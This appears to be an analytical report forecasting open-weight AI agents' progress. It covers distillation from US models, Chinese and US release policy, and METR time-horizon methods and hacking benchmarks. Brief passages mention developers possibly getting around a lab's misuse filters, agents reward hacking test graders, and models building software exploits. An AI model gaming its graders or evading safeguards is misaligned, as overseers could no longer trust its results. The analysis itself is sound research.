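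### Distillation

Distillation is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It lets a developer benefit from a rival's research without paying for it, so it shortens the lag as long as the rival's outputs are available. American companies forbid it in their terms of service. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all reported distillation attacks, according to the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*.

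These reports are good evidence that distillation happens, but not that it explains most of what Chinese models can do. In a joint report (2026), the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China attributed "much of" China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. The report cited federal findings that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect those models' outputs. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Claude Fable. But Lambert thinks distillation contributed relatively little, if anything, to Kimi K3, and that Moonshot is good at the same engineering as OpenAI and Anthropic.

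The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes indirect evidence that Kimi K3 was trained on Claude's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would include many examples of ordinary programming but few of hacking. We would expect a model trained on them to be strong at programming and weak at hacking, and Kimi K3 fits this pattern. On ExploitBench, a test of turning 41 known browser flaws into attacks, it scored 32%, against 76% for the leading American models. The American models gained full control of the target on 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

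Later models fit the distillation theory less well. In September 2026, an American developer reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Few people had access to Mythos Preview, so Z.ai would have had trouble collecting its outputs. AISI also found that Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 at hacking. The developers may have found ways around the filters, but it seems more likely that they taught their models much of this skill themselves. Kimi K3 may have been weak at hacking only because Moonshot had not yet concentrated on it.

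The next generation of Chinese models will be a better test. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes three American resources that Chinese developers have relied on: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in neighbouring countries, and the outputs of American models. In November 2026, the US government and the American laboratories moved to block all three. Parekh thinks the American lead, which was three to six months, is growing to nine. Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag is not evidence against this, because Moonshot released the model on its own service in October, before these restrictions.

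### Why developers publish their weights

A company that gives its best model away has to benefit in some other way. Lambert thinks most Chinese laboratories would prefer to work like Anthropic or OpenAI, but published weights because they needed users, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, the China analyst Graham Webster (2026) adds that open releases help start-ups attract investors and staff. They also ease the shortage of chips, since a company that cannot serve every customer can let other people run the model.

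The House Homeland Security Committee believes the releases are part of a state strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. It cites a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and the state funds and subsidised computing that help developers bear heavy losses. The two accounts are compatible, but they differ on how long open releases are likely to continue. A start-up that publishes weights to get noticed has less reason to do so once it is famous and has paying customers, whereas a government that wants other countries to depend on Chinese models might keep funding open releases long after that.

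There are some signs that companies are holding back. Alibaba has historically sold access to its largest models without publishing the weights. New Chinese licences also require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House committee. These licences bring in money from law-abiding companies but do little to stop anyone else from running the models. Moonshot publishes its weights after a short period of exclusive sales, which lasted 12 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If that period grew to several months, Moonshot's open weights would lag further behind the frontier even if its research kept pace.

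The strongest recent evidence suggests that near-frontier models will keep being released with open weights. In July 2026, just after the launch of Kimi K3, Alibaba announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters. Open-weight models are also popular with customers. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

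Some American companies have their own reasons to release open-weight models. Axios reports that Nvidia expects customisable models to increase demand for its chips, so it can profit from a model it gives away. This motive does not depend on Chinese policy and should last as long as Nvidia sells chips. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, released an open-weight model in July 2026, though Lambert considers it well below Kimi K3.

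Cheap open-weight models may also slow their closed competitors. Lambert agrees with Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee, that these models reduce the profits closed developers can reinvest and make it harder for them to raise money. This would tend to narrow the gap between open and closed models, although Lambert does not expect it to stop OpenAI or Anthropic from remaining among the world's most valuable companies.

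### Beijing's position

On July 17, 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Lambert took this as a direct commitment to open models. Because the speech came in the same week as Kimi K3, Lambert also inferred that the Chinese government saw no serious danger in models of that strength.

Webster reads the speech more cautiously. Xi turned next to security and control, and he ended by calling for better safeguards against losing control of AI. The phrase "open source and openness" also dates back to a 2017 Chinese AI plan, before large language models existed. Webster concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights at any time, so each release so far shows only that officials found that model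 acceptable.

Shortly before the speech, officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reported on the same day that policy analysts thought regulation might be about to change.

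The export controls on AI that China proposed on October 16 largely spare open releases. The draft restricts exports of models with more than two trillion parameters, but models that are already open are exempt and future open releases qualify for automatic licences, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, before the rules were final, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which exceeds the two-trillion-parameter threshold, 19 days after the draft came out.

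The draft would still let officials easily stop releases later, by no longer issuing automatic licences. Its rules on hacking could also conflict with its leniency towards open models. The draft would prohibit exports of technology that generates malicious code and restrict exports of technology that finds software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). A strong general-purpose model can do both. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. If officials treated such a model as a hacking tool, they might refuse to let its developer publish the next one.

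### Washington's measures

Most American proposals would limit the use of Chinese models in the United States without stopping their release. Axios, quoted in Interconnects, reported that the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would effectively bar Americans from using their models without a licence. The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. In their November 2026 report, the House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

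None of these measures would prevent a company in Beijing from posting weights online or someone in Brazil from downloading them. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was already on the Entity List when it published GLM-5.3. The measures could discourage releases indirectly, since a developer that publishes weights to win American users gains less if those users stay away. But federal contracting rules are unlikely to deter a criminal or a hobbyist who wants to run an agent.

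The United States has to act before publication to affect release. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. The limits on chips and distillation target such chokepoints. They cannot forbid a Chinese release, but they could make the released model weaker. Congress could require American developers to get a licence before publishing weights. Vagle (2026) points out in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment. A court might therefore strike down such a law.

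The US government is also encouraging American open-weight models. The House report calls for a national initiative to build them, and Congress is considering a bill to promote their use and publicise the risks of Chinese models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). If these efforts succeed, open releases will depend less on the Chinese government.

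### Unreleased models and release pauses

Open-weight models can narrow their lag behind public closed models without unusual progress if closed developers hold back their newest models. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

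If all the closed developers paused in this way and an open-weight model matched Claude Fable 5.2 in the spring of 2027, the public lag would fall to zero, but the open-weight model would be no better than it would have been without the pause. A general pause would therefore make the strict version's six-month limit easier to meet, but not its reliability threshold. A pause by Anthropic alone would have less effect because OpenAI and Google could still release better models.

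A pause might even hold open-weight models back, because outsiders cannot distil a model that they cannot query. A delay in training, by contrast, slows the closed developers and gives others time to catch up. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

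Companies may pull further ahead by using their unreleased models for AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research.

If only closed developers sped up, open-weight models would fall further behind. Suppose open-weight models start four months behind and keep improving at the old rate, while closed models improve twice as fast. After a year, closed models have made 24 months' worth of progress at the old rate. Open-weight models need 28 months from the start to reach that level, so they match that year's best closed model 16 months after it appears. At the end of the year, though, they would be level with the closed models of only eight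 months earlier, so a backward-looking measure would put the lag at eight months.

This is probably too pessimistic about open-weight models. Chinese developers can also use AI in their research, including their own and each other's models, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag at release suggests that Moonshot has sped up too. But Moonshot has fewer chips for testing the ideas its models generate, and its lag behind Anthropic's unreleased models is unknown.

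### What would end open releases

Near-frontier releases would end only if every developer capable of making them stopped. The most likely cause is an order from the Chinese government, since it would bind most of the leading developers at once. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would prompt such an order, because the Chinese internet is already under heavy surveillance and the best models need expensive hardware. Webster considers it "entirely possible" that the threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests would prompt one, but saw no sign in August 2026 that it had.

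That threat has since grown. When Webster wrote, British and American testers had found Kimi K3 well behind the best closed models at hacking. The two strongest open-weight models released since then have come much closer. There has also been at least one serious attack. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Beijing proposed automatic licences for open releases shortly afterwards, so the attack evidently did not turn it against them, though an attack on Chinese banks might.

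Lambert is more confident that open releases will continue, arguing that governments cannot effectively ban digital products and that open models will eventually cross every important threshold of ability, whether or not the law allows it. This may be true in the long run, but the forecast ends in 2029. Training a near-frontier model takes a large company with many chips, and a government can easily find such a company. A ban that delayed releases by a year would be enough to make the strict version of the forecast false.

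A Chinese ban or long delay seems to have a chance of about 10 to 15% a year. The estimate is low because the draft rules are lenient, but not much lower because progress in hacking is rapid. If the risk stays constant, the chance of avoiding either for three years is between 61% (0.85³) and 73% (0.9³). Releases have to continue only until one model meets all the conditions, so the chance would be higher if a reliable agent arrived sooner.

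If China did impose a ban, the best open-weight models would probably be American. The best American one now, Amazon's Ergo, is already borderline for the strict version's six-month limit, so open-weight models would probably miss that limit after a ban. They could still meet the loose version's limit unless American developers also stopped releasing weights or fell further behind.

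## How is reliability on long tasks measured?

A near-frontier model is of limited use as an unsupervised agent if it cannot finish long tasks. Both reliability thresholds are based on METR's time horizon, which tracks progress from one model to the next fairly well. But it is a poor guide to whether a model can reach the very high success rates that unsupervised work often needs, or to how well it does work that software cannot grade.

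### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agent. Around four people attempt a typical task, according to Fithian. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would the ordinary mean. For the 29% of tasks without valid human times, METR uses an expert's estimate.

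The agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR also checks for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the marking program without doing what the task asked. Finally, it fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The number α reflects the agent's general ability, and β is the amount by which the log odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. At the 50% horizon, T50, the odds are even and the left side is zero, so T50 = 2^(α/β). At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, and ln 4 is about 1.39, so:

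T80 = T50 × 2^(−1.39/β)

A steeper curve (a larger β) brings the 80% horizon closer to the 50% horizon.

A time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, but people often mistake it for how long the agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Completing many short jobs doesn't give an agent a long horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, for example, as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent could therefore cover its own costs by doing small, separate jobs even if its horizon were short, as long as something else kept the business running.

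The human times are also for people who are new to the work. METR compares these people to new hires or freelancers, and someone who already knew the project would often be faster. An agent with an eight-hour horizon might therefore replace much less than a day of an experienced employee's work.

### The half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a simpler description of how success falls with task length. In Ord's half-life model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. (The minutes are those a person would need.) If the agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length T50, it succeeds a quarter of the time on tasks twice as long:

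S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

Solving for t gives the task length at which the agent succeeds with probability q:

t = T50 × log₂(1/q)

The 80% horizon is then always 0.32 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 of it.

Suppose Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that METR added to its chart in November 2025, has a horizon of 58 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. From the 50% horizon, the half-life model predicts 19 minutes at 80%, slightly longer than the supposed 15, and about 50 seconds at 99%. A logistic curve through both points has a β of 0.71 and gives a 99% horizon of about 40 seconds. On either model, an agent that completes hour-long tasks about half the time would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

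The two models agree much less closely on Claude Opus 4.6. Its estimated horizons in February 2026 were 14.5 hours at 50% and just over an hour at 80%, whereas the half-life model would put the 80% horizon at more than four and a half hours. At 99%, the half-life model gives about 13 minutes and the logistic curve about 9 seconds, a difference of a factor of nearly 90.

METR does not report 99% horizons because an accurate estimate would need many more tasks, including very short ones, which are harder to design and time. Faulty tasks would also distort a 99% estimate far more than a 50% or 80% one. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time should fail about one task in a hundred, so one broken task among them would double its apparent failure rate. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two show similar trends.

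Even the 80% horizon is uncertain, because the fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on very long tasks can change the estimate for much shorter ones. If a new model does as well as its predecessor on shorter tasks and also solves a few of the longest ones, its curve may be flatter and its 80% horizon may be lower. Fithian found that, on 11 of 12 measures, a version with one slope for all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's version, which fits a separate slope for each model. With a single slope, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same for every model, so some of the difference in this ratio between Kimi K2 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6 is probably noise.

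The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon matters a good deal for the strict version of the forecast, which requires 80% success on 40-hour tasks. To meet that bar, an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 124 hours if the half-life model is right, 155 hours at Kimi K2 Thinking's ratio, or 550 hours at Claude Opus 4.6's. The highest figure is about two doublings above the lowest.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

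Some tasks are riskier than others of the same length, though the half-life model treats them as equally risky. When METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, it looked at the model's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, six attempts would have all succeeded or all failed on only about 3% of them.

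Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. If attempts were independent and the fitted curve were right, all of an agent's attempts at a task should have had the same outcome in about 60% of cases, but they did in 83%. Task length evidently leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a particular model.

A small change to the half-life model allows for this. Suppose the risk of failure per minute is constant within each task but differs between tasks, so that many tasks have a low risk and a few have a very high one. If the risks follow an exponential distribution, the average success rate is:

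S(t) = 1 / (1 + t/T50)

This is a logistic curve with β = ln 2, about 0.69, close to the 0.71 in the Kimi K2 Thinking example. Its 80% horizon is exactly a quarter of its 50% horizon. The exponential distribution is only a convenient assumption, but it shows that METR's curve is compatible with a constant risk of failure when tasks differ in difficulty. On a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon, the agent succeeds about 9% of the time, compared with 0.1% in Ord's model.

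An agent gains less from retrying if it fails the same tasks every time. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5% of the time. But an agent could also average 50% by always succeeding on a third of tasks, always failing on another third, and having an even chance on each attempt at the rest. Three attempts would then raise its success rate only to 62.5%, and no number of attempts could raise it above two-thirds. Retrying also requires some way to recognise a success.

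An agent that fails on the same kinds of jobs each time is easier to use than one that fails unpredictably, because the operator can learn which jobs to give it. If an agent has to cover its costs, succeeding dependably on one kind of job could be worth more than a higher average success rate across all jobs.

### How quickly horizons have grown

METR's original paper in March 2025 found that the frontier's 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026, enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks worth eight hours or more, from 14 to 31. The recent trend became steeper:

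| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, using old estimates for the earliest models |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

Some of this acceleration came from the choice of tasks. With the new set, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. These changes make the trend line steeper, even though the models are the same. METR considers the revised tasks better overall, but thinks their difficulty probably follows a slightly different pattern.

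METR's method does not force the trend to be exponential. As Fithian points out, METR calculates the horizons without using release dates and adds the dates only when it plots the results. In its 2025 paper, METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date.

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a statistical penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction probably explains why the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours in February to the 12 hours Cotra gave on March 5. The drop is small compared with the estimate's wide confidence interval.

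The interval is so wide because the test had become too easy. METR warned in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks. When an agent passes most of the long tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which the agent's success rate drops to 50%. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, so these were the least well measured. The strict version's 40-hour threshold was therefore beyond the reliable range of the test that METR used for most of 2026.

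The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single horizon. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while the horizons rose by 28 to 47% once people's failed attempts were counted. METR's average leaves those attempts out, even though a person who gives up after six hours has shown that the task would take them longer than that. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and true growth would be faster than measured.

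### METR's November 2026 update

On November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published new results from METR's tests of public models. According to Newsroom America, the new task set includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set. The lengths of these new tasks are estimates, so it is still uncertain how long such work takes people.

The exponential trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, falls between the revised estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024.

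*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success) took up a sizable share of developers' computing power and could no longer expand so quickly. That reasoning is plausible, but a doubling time of 3.6 months is still almost exactly tenfold a year, so the slowdown has not appeared so far.

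METR's headline figures are for 50% success, but the strict version requires 80% success on tasks that take 40 hours, a working week. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours, its 80% horizon would be about 13 hours on the half-life model, 10 hours at Kimi K2 Thinking's ratio between the two horizons, and 3 hours at Claude Opus 4.6's. Its 80% horizon would need to double between one and a half and four more times to meet the threshold. GPT-6 Astra is a closed model, so an open-weight agent would probably reach the threshold later.

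The update's results on judgment were much less impressive. METR asked models to design evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. It also asked the models to score philosophical arguments, which they did less well than people, Newsroom America reports. Still, METR rated the best evaluation designs of a year earlier "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". That rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can be just good enough to pass and still not be worth using.

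Nobody can yet fit a doubling time to results like these. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did badly on them. He said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

### Messy work

METR's main tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Most jobs also involve other people and hard-to-score goals. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of with automatic tests. A project's maintainers may reject code that passes every test.

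Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the original study's headline should have been that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of its tasks, which METR itself regarded as closer to real work. This is a fair criticism of how people read the chart, but the 30% figure is from early 2025, when the best horizons were around an hour, so it is a poor estimate of what agents can do in late 2026.

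A forecast depends more on whether agents improve at messy work at the same rate as on benchmark tasks. If they stay, say, five doublings behind, the date slips by a fixed amount, but if they improve more slowly, the delay keeps growing. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though at very different levels, which favours a fixed delay. The company data that Naam collected suggest a growing one, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart had implied. Those data are closer to real work, but they cover only four months at one company, and Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolated from the ECI rather than measured directly.

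For some kinds of work, a time horizon may have no useful meaning, because the method assumes that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. This assumption holds well for METR's software tasks. But Fithian cites work by METR in which the link between task length and difficulty for AI was weak for understanding videos, and another study in which it was weak across a broad range of paid work. For example, an agent that runs a small business might write its software without trouble but fail at a five-minute exchange with a customer.

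### Why longer tasks fail more often

Some researchers measure a task by the number of steps it requires, which lets them lengthen it without changing anything else. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine models in 10,664 runs on four kinds of artificial task. Three involved keeping track of account balances, a changing variable or a series of edits to a piece of text. In the fourth, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link to find the next one, so it could not plan the route in advance. These are some of the success rates on that task:

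| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |

If each step succeeds with the same probability r, a task of H steps succeeds with probability r^H. This is the half-life model with steps in place of minutes. Mittal found that it fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The table, however, shows something closer to a sudden drop. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on 87% of tasks at 8 steps, which would imply 76% at 16 steps, but it succeeded on only 13%. A forecast based only on the short tasks would have been far too optimistic.

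Mittal interprets this as a risk of error that rises during a run. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. But the agents rarely recovered from a mistake, so many later steps were wrong because of an earlier one. The fall in accuracy therefore does not show that new mistakes became more frequent. Mittal's projections to longer tasks also need care, because they give 42% success at 8 steps from an average per-step reliability of 61%, while 0.61⁸ is only about 2%. Averaging over models with very different reliabilities might produce the higher figure.

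The number of dependent steps in a run seems to matter more than the amount of text the models have to keep track of. When Mittal shortened the history that the models could see, success fell faster as steps were added. When the models received all the instructions at once, it fell at about the same rate as before. An agent that must pay for its own computing has an incentive to shorten its history to save money, but this experiment suggests that doing so would make it less reliable.

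The absolute numbers are out of date because Mittal's models were mostly small or from 2024, and current agents routinely take far more than 16 steps. The arithmetic still applies to current agents. If a 40-hour task takes 1,000 steps, an agent needs 99.98% reliability per step to finish it 80% of the time, or about one fatal mistake in every 4,500 steps. A fatal mistake is one the agent does not notice and repair, so catching more errors raises the success rate, as does making fewer.

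Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, examined what goes wrong in somewhat newer agents, based on versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4. They defined a task's length as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need to complete it, so an agent's wasted actions didn't count. They then lengthened tasks by adding necessary steps or joining several tasks, and collected more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. The task length at which agents broke down varied widely. Robot agents could fail completely at three steps in a row, while web agents often handled that length well.

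As tasks grew longer, planning and memory errors became the main causes of failure. In one database task, for example, an agent deleted the backup before it had finished moving the data. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify the failures and checked its classifications against those of human experts on 40 runs. The agreement score was 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the experts' agreement with one another was only 0.61. They conclude that larger models alone will not be enough and that agents need better planning, memory and control. Their evidence supports their account of why agents fail better than it supports their prediction about larger models, because a stronger model might also make fewer planning errors.

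### Comparison with human reliability

People also fail more often on longer tasks, so a fixed success rate may be an unfair standard. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a different measure, the longest task on which an AI is more reliable than the people METR hired. This is the point where the logistic curves for the AI and for people cross:

log₂(t) = (α_AI − α_human) / (β_AI − β_human)

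GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2.3 hours, but its human-relative horizon, the task length up to which it was more reliable than METR's contractors, was 4.5 hours. The human-relative horizon had doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon had doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. If the human-relative trend continued, AI would overtake the contractors at every task length by September 2026, or by April 2027 if people were actually much more reliable than the contractors had been.

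The formula explains much of the difference in speed. As the AI's curve flattens towards the slope of the human curve, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point grows without limit. Near that point, a modest improvement in the AI can produce an enormous increase in the horizon. Small errors in the human curve also have large effects, which makes the result fragile.

The human curve is also the weakest part of METR's data. According to the post, METR thinks the contractors had too little incentive to finish long tasks. The contractors' curve gives a 22% chance of success on 16-hour tasks and about 3% on month-long tasks, although METR's tasks were all much shorter than a month. Employees finish month-long projects far more often than 3% of the time, partly because they can ask for help, take extra time or change the plan.

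The comparison does show that the strict version is demanding. On the same curve, METR's contractors would complete about 11% of 40-hour tasks, while the forecast requires an agent to complete 80%. An agent could fall far short of that threshold and still be a better choice than a freelancer, particularly if it costs less. Customers who can check the work before paying may care mainly about how the agent compares with a freelancer. The absolute failure rate matters more for an agent running unsupervised for a month, because it has to pay for its failures out of its own income.

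## How far do open-weight agents trail on long tasks?

Open-weight agents seem to be further behind on long tasks than in general ability. In December 2026, Raschka put the general lag at about three months, while most estimates from long tasks fall between four and eight months. But nearly all of those estimates come from software and hacking tasks, and each depends on a few models.

### Time horizons in 2025

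In June 2025, METR published time horizons for six Chinese open-weight models, four from DeepSeek and two from Alibaba's Qwen. It ran each model eight times on 131 tasks and concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models could work autonomously about as well as frontier models from late 2024. The table pairs each DeepSeek model with the newest closed model whose 50% horizon it matched or beat. The last row adds Kimi K2 Thinking, which a commenter on *How far behind are open models?* cited as METR's most recent test of a Chinese model.

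| Open-weight model | 50% horizon | Closed model | 50% horizon | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 18 min | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 18 min | 6 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 27 min | o1-preview (September 2024) | 22 min | 4 months |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (March 2025) | 23 min | o1-preview (September 2024) | 22 min | 6 months |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (May 2025) | 31 min | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated (October 2024) | 29 min | 7 months |
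| Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 58 min | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 54 min | 8 months |

The lag was shortest for DeepSeek-R1 and then grew, and Ihle and colleagues found the same pattern on ordinary benchmarks. All of these lag estimates are imprecise. For example, METR's confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1-0528's time horizon is 13 to 64 minutes, which covers closed models released three to eleven months earlier. METR also spent only about one working day adapting its scaffold to each model, so it may have underestimated what the models can do.

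DeepSeek-R1-0528 looks further behind OpenAI's o3, the best closed model at the time, at 80% success than at 50%. METR measured a 50% horizon of 92 minutes for o3, and DeepSeek-R1-0528's was a third of that. At 80%, its horizon was just under 4 minutes, less than a fifth of o3's 20 minutes. If open-weight models generally fell further behind as the required success rate rose, the strict version of the forecast would be much harder to meet. But one model is little evidence for that, and the older DeepSeek-R1 had a slightly longer 80% horizon than R1-0528, which suggests that noise is a large part of the difference.

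Most of these lags are well above the 3.5 months that Epoch AI estimated for general ability over roughly the same period. Task length may not be the reason. Open-weight models also had long lags on private benchmarks, so the lags on METR's tasks may be long because developers had not trained for those tasks. A better comparison would give the same models short and long tasks from a single field.

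### Short and long hacking tests

Britain's AI Security Institute made such a comparison in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each a candidate for the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

The short test had 70 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, from tasks suited to a novice with some technical background to tasks that usually need ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

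The long test, called The Last Ones, was an attack on a simulated company network. Its 32 sequential steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking even at release.

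Both open-weight models therefore trailed by more on the long test. Difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain this, because GLM-5.2 lagged by four months at all four levels of the short test, although only eight tasks were at the expert level. But the difference between four months and seven is uncertain, because Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are successive versions of one model, so GLM-5.2 was only one version further behind on the long test than on the short one. AISI also considers the long test's results weaker evidence, since it has far fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks.

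AISI could not tell why the models stalled. A model may lack the hacking skill that a particular step requires, or it may be unable to keep planning and acting over a long run. A missing hacking skill would matter little to an agent that runs an online shop, and developers could probably train models in it, but poor persistence would affect every kind of long job. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. We would expect poor persistence to slow a model gradually, so the sudden stop fits a missing skill somewhat better.

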